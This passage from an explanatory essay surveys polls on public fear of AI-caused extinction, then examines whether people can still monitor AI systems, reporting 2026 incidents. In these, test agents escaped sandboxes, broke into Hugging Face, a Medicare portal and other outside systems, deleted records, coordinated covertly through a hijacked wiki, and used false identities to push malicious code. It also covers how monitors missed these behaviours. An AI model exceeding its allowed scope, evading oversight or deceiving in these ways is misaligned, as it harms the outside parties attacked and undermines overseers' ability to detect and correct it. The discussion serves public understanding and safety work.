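In a fuller account, published in Public Opinion Quarterly in 1970, Lee described two separate views of the computer, as a useful tool and as an awesome thinking machine. The same person could hold both, welcoming computers while feeling uneasy about them. A pollster who asked only whether people were for or against computers would have missed this. Computers in 1963 did little that resembled thinking, apart from examples such as Samuel's checkers program, so people were probably reacting more to the idea of a thinking machine than to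 anything a machine had done.

A 1971 national survey sponsored by the American Federation of Information Processing Societies and Time magazine had a similar result. *Social Correlates of Public Attitudes Toward New Communication Technologies* (Reese, Shoemaker and Danielson, 1987) reports that a little over half of the sample thought computers were dehumanising people and making them too dependent, but an even larger share believed computers would improve life.

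Ahl (1976), in *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society*, repeated some statements from a 1971 survey to 843 people in the United States and Germany for the magazine Creative Computing. In 1971, 54% had agreed that computers dehumanise society by treating everyone as a number. Four years later only 37% of the adults agreed, which the magazine called "a rather positive shift in attitude". But about a third of Ahl's respondents had training or experience with computers, and some were German, so the drop could reflect a different mix of respondents rather than a change in opinion.

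Later surveys found more worry about what other people might do with computers. The Christian Science Monitor's *US weighs computers* reported around 1980 on a national survey by Louis Harris, in which 60% of Americans thought computers had improved the quality of life, but 80% thought computers made it easier to obtain confidential information improperly. Reese and his colleagues telephoned 1,076 Texans in 1984, and 52% agreed that the government would be able to use new communication technology to invade people's privacy.

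Older Texans were more pessimistic than younger ones on most questions in that survey. Today young people worry more about AI than older people do, though about different things. In Ahl's survey, too, students and people aged 20 and under felt more threatened by computers than other adults did.

None of these questions was about extinction. Comparable polls are scarce between the mid-1980s and the 2020s, so nobody can trace public opinion continuously from Lee's interviews to the present. The early surveys do show that unease about thinking machines is at least sixty years old and that it has coexisted with optimism.

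### One question, asked again

On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, 46% in all.

Critics objected on social media that YouGov had primed people to worry. Just before the question, it had asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence and had quoted an open letter about "profound risks to society and humanity". So YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens on 7–11 April. It left out the question about intelligence, moved the letter later, and listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction. It also let people answer that such an end was impossible, as 10% did. The result was again 46%, so the alarming lead-in had evidently made little difference.

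The figure had fallen three points to 43% when YouGov put the question to 1,989 adults on 20 November 2023, barely more than chance variation between samples would produce. The share who were not at all concerned rose from 17% to 23%. The public had not become more worried about extinction over those seven months, even though company leaders and leading scientists had signed a statement about the risk during that time.

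Concern about AI ending humanity rose later, mostly among liberals. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were.

Other polls show a political divide in 2026. In late September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. A year earlier, Clearer Thinking, a group that studies reasoning and decision-making, had found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI. Its measure covered sixteen worries, from inequality to the suffering of AI systems, so it is a poor baseline for the fear of extinction. But the finding suggests that AI was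 not yet a partisan subject in 2025.

One plausible explanation for the increase is that President Trump publicly opposed slowing AI down, which made support for AI look like a Republican position and worry about it look like a Democratic one. The timing fits, but these polls cannot show the cause. If party loyalty is the reason, part of the increase reflects what people think of Trump rather than what they have learned about AI.

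### Why 27% and 73% can both be right

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of registered voters said AI was likely to cause human extinction. Four months later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. These figures don't establish that fear rose, because the first measures belief that extinction is likely and the second measures concern about a possible threat.

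| Pollster and date | Who answered | What they were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April 2023 | 20,810 US adults | How concerned they were that AI would end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov, 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 US adult citizens | How likely AI was to end the human race | 44% at least somewhat likely |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered US voters | Whether humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
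| Quinnipiac University, released 30 September 2026 | US adults | How concerned they were that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very and 35% somewhat concerned |

These figures don't show a trend, because the pollsters changed the question, the answer options and the people surveyed. Comparing the questions about concern would suggest that fear rose from 46% in 2023 to 73% in 2026, while comparing the questions about likelihood would suggest that it fell from 44% to 27%.

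People can be concerned about an event without thinking it likely, as drivers are about a crash when they put on a seat belt. Suppose, for illustration, that people call extinction likely if they put its chance above 50%, and say they are concerned if they put it above 5%. If 27 people in a group of 100 put the chance above 50%, 46 put it between 5% and 50%, and 27 put it lower, a pollster would find that 27% of the group think extinction is likely and 73% are concerned about it.

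The two questions also concern different events. Something can threaten human survival without ending it, as nuclear weapons have since the 1950s. Quinnipiac's wording is very easy to agree with because it refers to "future" systems that "could" "potentially" be a threat. Someone who denies any concern must either be fairly sure that no AI system will ever be dangerous or not care.

Timing probably mattered too. The Argument polled voters before AI researchers and company leaders issued their warnings in September, and Quinnipiac published its poll afterward. The warnings may have raised concern, but these two polls cannot show by how much. To measure that, The Argument would have to ask voters the same question again.

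The time frame in a question can change the answer just as much. In the second April 2023 poll, 18% of Americans thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, from any cause, and 51% thought it was at least somewhat likely to end within a thousand years. The Argument's 27% figure has no time frame, so it may combine people who expect to die because of AI with people who are thinking of the distant future.

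Press reports blur these differences further. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* (2026) quoted a figure of 63% from a September Politico poll about the odds of AI leading to human extinction. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents, apparently in the same poll, warned of "moderate risk". Two days later, Landymore (2026) published *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. Terror is an emotion, though, and many people judge the risk to be moderate without feeling terrified.

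### What happens when people have to choose

Naming a danger makes people more likely to worry about it. In YouGov's second 2023 poll, before any cause was mentioned, 43% of respondents said they were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. Later in the poll, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone who worries about nuclear weapons ending humanity must also worry about humanity ending. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy, in which a specific story seems more probable than the general event that includes it.

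In the same poll, 25% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion wiping out humanity. Some of the people who say they are concerned about AI may also not be seriously worried.

Polls show more clearly how people compare dangers when they have to choose between them. In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 adult citizens to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change with 34%, a pandemic with 26% and an asteroid with 22%. Robots or AI came fifth with 16%, and aliens got 2%.

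When people had only three choices, fear of nuclear war held up well, but fear of AI fell to about a third of its 2023 level and fear of aliens almost vanished. The comparison is rough because the polls were two years apart and used different lists, but it suggests that in mid-2025 AI was a secondary fear for most people who had it.

Forced choices can also mislead, because picking one issue leaves fewer choices for the others. Among Democrats, 56% used one of their three choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. This may explain why only 12% of Democrats picked AI, compared with 18% of Republicans, even though other polls show liberals more worried about it.

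### How much the fear matters to people

Only 6% of the voters in The Argument's poll named AI as one of their two top issues. Another 25% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not name it as a top issue. More than nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction likely considered at least two other issues more important.

In these figures, fear of extinction barely affects how voters rank the issues. Even among the 6% who named AI, only about a third thought extinction likely, so the rest presumably had other worries, such as jobs. But the headline "don't care" goes too far, since a voter who struggles to pay the rent can care about extinction and still put prices first. Many voters also doubt that politicians can do anything about extinction, and someone who expects it in 500 years has no reason to rank it above current medical bills.

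Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affect their own lives. The August 2025 YouGov poll somewhat supports this. In it, 62% expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created, but only 22% of workers were very or fairly worried about their own job.

Jain also thinks opinion could shift quickly after a crisis. He compares AI to abortion, where polls before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade in 2022 gave little sign of how badly the ruling would hurt Republicans. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that voters won't treat AI as urgent until there is a crisis. Jain said that anyone who claims to know the political implications is lying.

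When Quinnipiac asked respondents which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Better monitoring of machines would do little about misuse by people, because an AI that helps a criminal may be doing what its user wants. The question allowed only one answer, so respondents who chose misuse may also fear autonomous agents. With 73% concerned about a threat to human survival, many probably do.

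Nevertheless, people fear losing control of AI enough to want the government to act. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on a survey that the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research published in October. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. In the same survey, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right, and 8% said it was too slow.

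Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), shows how these fears combine. He worried mainly that a train of self-driving trucks would take his job, but he also mentioned *The Terminator*, the film in which robots kill nearly everyone, and said that people relate to it. He added that he could do nothing to control AI.

Democrats and Republicans disagree more about how dangerous AI is than about what to do about it. In the same survey, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, but most people in both parties wanted it kept under human control. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

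More Americans want to slow AI development than stop it. When Quinnipiac gave people four options for what American AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The public is therefore closer to Amodei's proposal to "pace" AI than to the 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. But the public's reasons may differ from his, since 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

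### Does the public expect AI to cause a war?

Pollsters have seldom asked people whether they fear that AI could lead to war. The August 2025 YouGov poll came closest by asking how AI had affected "international peace and security". Thirty-six percent thought the effect had been negative, 14% thought it had been positive, and 28% saw no real impact. Another 23% did not know, a higher share than for most other subjects in the poll.

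This question was about the past and could cover anything from election interference to drones, so it does not measure how many people expect AI to start a war. The extinction polls do not help much either, because they list AI and nuclear war as separate causes. Someone who fears that a faulty AI will trigger a nuclear war has to pick one cause or use up two choices, and nobody can tell from the totals how many people had this fear.

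In April 2023, 66% of Americans were concerned about a world war ending humanity, while 46% were concerned about AI doing so. A pollster could connect the two subjects by asking how likely people think it is that an AI system will cause a war that no government intended.

### Outside the United States

Americans are among the most worried people in the world about AI. *How People Around the World View AI* (Pew Research Center, 2025), a survey of 25 countries, found that about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. The share was only 16% in South Korea, and the median across all the countries was 34%. The question covered AI in daily life rather than extinction, but the differences between countries are a reason not to treat American polls as world opinion.

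After the September warnings, YouGov published an article titled *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. On 10 September 2026, it asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". Someone who puts the chance at 5% might well call it realistic but would not call it likely, so comparing the British answers with The Argument's 27% or Quinnipiac's 73% cannot show which country is more afraid.

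### Do warnings distract from present harms?

Critics often say the extinction warnings distract from harm AI is already doing, such as reproducing racial bias, spreading false information or putting people out of work. In June 2023 the journal Nature made this case in an editorial titled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The worry is reasonable, since people have limited attention and the threat of extinction can easily draw it away from other problems.

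In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people less worried about AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants and published their analysis plans in advance. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. Participants then rated how much various harms worried them. Because the assignment was random, differences between the groups' ratings can be attributed to the headlines.

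Study participants who read headlines about catastrophe became more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms. They were also much more worried about immediate harms to begin with. So worrying more about extinction does not seem to make people worry less about bias or unemployment.

Quinnipiac's polls support the same conclusion, though less strongly. In September 2026, after weeks of news about extinction, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. The figure was almost the same in March, months before the company leaders' warnings. If talk of extinction crowded out everyday worries, it should have fallen. But the polls had no comparison group, so other news may have raised the figure while the warnings lowered it.

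Attitudes can also move more or less depending on how much people have already heard. YouGov ran a small test of this in April 2023, when it asked three randomly chosen groups different versions of a question about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% when the question mentioned the technology leaders' warning, and 60% when it also included the critics' reply. YouGov concluded that the wording had little effect. There was probably no large effect, but with only about 330 people in each group, the test could easily have missed a real difference of five points.

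Hoes and Gilardi measured what people worry about after reading a few headlines, so their experiments don't show whether extinction warnings divert legislators' time, research funding or front-page coverage from other harms of AI. Time a parliament spends on extinction is time it cannot spend on biased hiring software, even if every member cares about both. To test for this kind of distraction, researchers would have to compare hearings, budgets and laws before and after the warnings. Some measures would address both concerns. For example, an independent inspector with access to a company's models could look for discrimination as well as for signs that an AI system is evading control.

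## Can people still monitor AI systems in 2026?

People can still monitor AI systems in 2026, but they often do it after the event and leave most of the reading to other AI systems. In the year's best-documented incidents, AI agents broke into real computer systems, and some of the break-ins went unnoticed for months, though the known damage was limited. Monitoring is difficult partly because people are poor at watching machines that seldom go wrong, a problem much older than AI.

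### How well do people watch machines?

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed signals. The psychologist Norman Mackworth devised a test, which he described in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial, one step a second. They had to press a key whenever it took a double step, which happened a dozen times each half-hour. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about a quarter after that, although the task had not become harder.

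Rare faults are also harder to spot than common ones. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In 1,000 pictures, that is 35 missed tools out of 500, compared with 3 out of 10. Making a machine more reliable therefore reduces the number of faults its monitor misses, but makes the monitor more likely to miss each fault that remains.

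*Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explains why people struggle to monitor automated systems. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. That person gets little practice and loses the skill. If the designers chose a computer because it decides faster than people can, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but Bainbridge asked who would notice when the alarm stopped working. Anthropic's filters against helping to build biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

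Later experiments measured automation bias. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system looked after the engines. Volunteers whose system had constant reliability caught about a third of its failures, while those whose system varied in reliability caught about four-fifths. When volunteers only had to watch the engines, they caught nearly all the failures.

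In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared students who had a computer aid with students who had only the instruments. When the aid failed to point out a problem, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it.

Experienced people are better at catching an AI's mistakes, but they still miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the rating was correct and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for the most experienced.

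None of these volunteers was checking the work of an AI agent, and experimenters plant errors more often than a good system makes them. But the radiologists had the scans and the students had working instruments, so access to independent evidence was not enough to catch the errors. The officers who caught NORAD's false alarms in 1979 and 1980 also had independent evidence, and they deliberately checked it.

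### How much of the work do people still check?

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (October 2026). This figure measures human involvement in the work, which is different from checking it. A programmer who tells an agent what to build and accepts the result has steered the change, perhaps without reading the code. Someone might also have reviewed the other roughly 12% of changes afterwards.

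Anthropic's figures also don't measure how much of Claude's work people examined, or how carefully. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported in August that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that the company added to its products. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) repeats a critic's point that Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks.

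Checking each piece of work may also be getting harder. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that AI systems' ability to make their work look good is improving faster than their ability to do it well, especially where quality is hard to judge. A user seems to be making good progress and later finds that much of it was illusory. This argument is based on impressions from using the systems, not on measurements. If it is right, a quick look at an AI's work is a less reliable check than it used to be.

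### The break-in at Hugging Face

The clearest record of how monitoring works under pressure comes from the break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but they got out and attacked Hugging Face because it seemed likely to hold material that would help them with the test. In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories.

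OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents through a shared software store, and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Investigators traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, but the staff on call advised against stopping it, saying there was no need.

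On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the software store offline. Staff investigated the next day and found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The staff shut the store down, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and allowed cybersecurity tests to resume on 7 July. A day later, agents got back on the internet through a different flaw.

In these weeks the alarms worked and people looked at what had set them off, but they did not understand what it meant. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for responding did not know about the message board or grasp why communication between agents mattered. Monitoring failed here in much the same way as it did for the officers who approved an AI's targets in twenty seconds, though OpenAI's staff had weeks.

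Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent system had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose agent system it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July OpenAI received another alert, about activity on its own network. On 20 July, investigators following up that alert found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies realised that they were probably looking into the same incident.

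Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives about 17,600 actions over roughly four and a half days, an average of two to three a minute. The employee in the earlier sampling example, who reads one action a minute, could not have kept up even without sleeping.

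OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. It had switched some of them off so that the test would show the models' full abilities. This is a sensible way to measure ability, and the main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. But it also means that very capable agents were running where they had the fewest restraints, so monitoring needed to be better there than elsewhere.

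### Break-ins that took longer to come to light

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, as Information Age (November 2026) reported in "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach". The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

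The gap of two to four months includes the time OpenAI took to notice and any time it then took to tell the government. Both kinds of delay have much the same effect on the people involved, because the Australian government could not correct something it had not heard about. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes a similar case, in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages and impersonated one of its administrators. OpenAI seems to have known about it for months before the public did.

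Anthropic reviewed its own records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. On 30 July, it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. The prompts told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. According to the company's later assessment, each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

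In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts and stopped when it concluded that they were real.

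Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test records but missed one set. Staff found the missing set in August while assembling records for METR, the independent testing organisation. A scan of it revealed a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January.

Understanding the cases also took time. In July Anthropic said the models seemed to have attacked real systems because they believed everything was simulated. It told Congress much the same in a letter that it later walked back, as Mowshowitz recounts. In September Anthropic said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

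To test the July explanation, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited the evidence available to it. When they made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue the task.

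The UK government's AI Security Institute had a similar problem in tests between 25 and 28 July, in which it deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, the model sent malicious code to an unrelated software project and used a false identity to press for its approval. An outside developer warned that the code was malicious, and the project never accepted it. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model kept trying until the run reached its length limit.

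| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed | Delay | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI made the link on 20 July | Up to 5 days for Hugging Face; 9 days for OpenAI | Code run on 41 servers; four private repositories copied |
| OpenAI agent at Medicare portal | June | Australian government heard in September | 2–4 months, including any delay in telling it | Minor, according to the prime minister |
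| Three Claude break-ins | Before 30 July | Anthropic, searching its records | Found only after the runs had ended | Database entered; user data copied and records deleted |
| Fourth Claude break-in | January | Anthropic in August | About 7 months | Outside systems entered |
| Claude in the UK test | 25–28 July | Outside developer | Noticed during the attack | None found |

The targets detected the incidents fastest. Hugging Face was watching its own systems, and the developer had only one piece of code to read and a reason to read it carefully. The companies running the agents had far more activity to review, and they expected much of it to look like an attack because they had asked for attacks. Relying on targets to raise the alarm would still be a mistake, because Anthropic found its four cases by searching its own records.

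The table can include only incidents that somebody found, so its "Delay" column omits any break-in that is still undiscovered, which makes monitoring look better than it is. Anthropic's later and much wider search is some reassurance, because it found the same four cases and no others as severe, but no comparable search covers the whole industry.

### What did METR conclude?

In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models as "low", up from "very low" in February. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to the break-ins. The *Risk Report* also disclosed some monitoring failures. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists, among other lapses, a case in which unrestricted agents had unmonitored access to sensitive resources.

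In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk from misalignment was low in July 2026. Their main reason was that the models could not do enough harm, rather than that Anthropic's safeguards or training would prevent it. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

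This kind of reassurance gets weaker as models improve. If the July models were safe mainly because they were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, their safety is weak evidence that their successors will be safe, even if monitoring stays as good as it was.

The review describes itself as relatively lightweight and is based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

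METR had much more access for its next review, which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for monitoring because faster research gives people less time to study each model before the next one arrives. Anthropic thought its research had sped up significantly but had not doubled in pace, which is its early warning threshold. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed that threshold.

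Readers cannot fully check that judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help rival developers. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Having an outside monitor inside the company is better than relying on the company's word alone, but the public still has to trust both organisations about evidence it cannot see.

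### Can researchers see inside the models?

Most monitoring of AI agents relies on their actions and written reasoning. Interpretability researchers instead study the activity inside the network. If their methods worked well enough, monitors could detect what a model conceals, because they would no longer depend on the model's own account.

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain fully how its models work by breaking each network into parts that people could understand. On 3 December 2026 it announced that it had moved towards safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating internal activity into ordinary text has gone better, and Anthropic already uses tools that do this in some of its monitors. The team does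 not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems directly. Two leading teams have now scaled back the same goal, which is fair evidence that people will not fully understand these models soon. It is weaker evidence against partial understanding, which may be enough to catch some kinds of misbehaviour.

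When Anthropic used these methods to investigate the break-ins, the internal evidence "weakly suggested" that some of Mythos 5's statements about being in a simulation were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. A result like this helps an investigator who has weeks to work and other evidence to compare it with, but it would be a poor basis for stopping an agent in the middle of a task.

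The need is also becoming more urgent, because monitors may learn less from written reasoning than they used to. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Reid and colleagues had called written reasoning one of the best tools available, so monitors could lose some of their best evidence before they have a dependable replacement.

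### Were the agents "rogue"?

Some security experts think the incidents of 2026 have been badly misdescribed. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, Ross McKerchar says the Hugging Face case is more about containment than about an attacker. He thinks the basic security practices of the past three decades still determine what happens. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* warns that "17,600 actions do not make a rogue AI" and distinguishes what the models did from what the systems around them allowed. Moody calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits headlines and hides more important questions.

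A good deal of evidence supports this view. Anthropic's tests were connected to the internet by mistake, and the company thinks its four break-ins would not have happened otherwise. TechSpot quotes it as calling them a "failure of operational security". In all four, the models kept to their assigned task, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents. OpenAI's agents did coordinate, but they too were trying to complete their tests.

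Others suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asked whether the disclosure was partly marketing, and one of the firm's analysts joked that Anthropic was boasting of three victims to OpenAI's one. But Anthropic was about to sell shares and had little to gain from admitting that Claude had deleted a stranger's records.

"Rogue" is a poor word if it suggests rebellion, since a machine can be dangerous without rebelling, like Wiener's war machine. But blaming only the security leaves out the models' behaviour. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. If the connection were the whole explanation, the rates should have been about the same.

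The lower rate of 30% is hard to interpret. The newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The AI Security Institute also found that newer models behaved better in its tests, but XenoSpectrum reports that the institute could not rule out that they were cautious because they recognised a test. If that was the reason, the improvement would be of little use outside testing.

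The choice of word matters little for monitoring, because agents did things nobody wanted for hours or days before the people in charge understood and stopped them, whether the cause was a careless setting or a model's reckless behavior. McKerchar's diagnosis is in one way the more hopeful, because engineers know how to fix a badly isolated network. It also implies that much depends on engineers isolating networks correctly every time.

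### Who monitors the AI monitors?

The best argument that people can still monitor AI systems is that AI can read the records for them. After finding the January break-in, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At one record a minute, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read the flagged records and about 4,000 years to read the full set.

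AI monitors can also work while an agent is running. Anthropic tested its newer tools on the break-ins and found that its live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught these behaviours. The filters on its public Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked all three cases the company studied in depth. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic built some of the tools after the incidents, and behaviour is easier to catch when one already knows what it looks like.

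One objection to using AI monitors is that people then have to trust them. Anthropic's first search, which used an AI agent, missed a set of records. One of its newer monitors, which reviews agents' reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's claim that nothing was real. Redwood Research likewise finds that a second AI is a useful reviewer but has systematic limitations.

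A second AI monitor may help less than it seems, because both can make the same mistakes, as NORAD's satellites and radars could. Models from the same company, trained on similar material, are more likely to share blind spots than a satellite's heat sensor and a radar are.

One advantage of AI monitors over human ones is that people can test them repeatedly on the same case. Anthropic could run its monitors on the Mythos 5 records and find out which of them failed, whereas a human reviewer cannot read the same record twice as if for the first time. With enough of these tests, people could trust a monitor based on its past performance, as they trust a smoke detector.

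Such tests cover only failures that somebody has thought of. Anthropic had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, and it expects other gaps remain. Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure and whether the tests are good enough. The August risk report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which may catch mistakes in the argument, but a reader who doubts Claude will want someone else to make those judgments.

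## Would losing oversight of AI lead to human extinction?

Losing oversight of AI could lead to human extinction, but only if some AI systems also pursued aims incompatible with human survival and had the means to kill everyone, including those who survived a first attack. Researchers and critics disagree most about whether AI systems would pursue such aims.

In 2026, AI agents escaped oversight for days or months without killing anyone, so the claim that losing oversight would lead to extinction needs its own argument. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that this argument is about literal extinction, not the wider range of outcomes that some people call "doom".

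### The argument in five premises

1. AI systems come to exceed people at the tasks that confer power, such as research, engineering, hacking, strategy and persuasion.
2. People cannot correct these systems in time.
3. Some of the systems pursue aims that conflict with human survival.
4. Those systems have the means to kill everyone.
5. Nobody can stop them.

Without oversight, it is harder to notice a fault in an AI system and repair it, or switch the system off, before it does serious harm. It is also harder to defeat the system once the harm has begun. But we can't infer from a loss of oversight what goals the systems have or what weapons they could get.

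### Will AI exceed people at the tasks that confer power?

The human brain is unlikely to be the limit of what a thinking system can do. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith notes that neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips run at about two billion cycles a second. The skull also limits the brain's size, and nobody can copy a brain.

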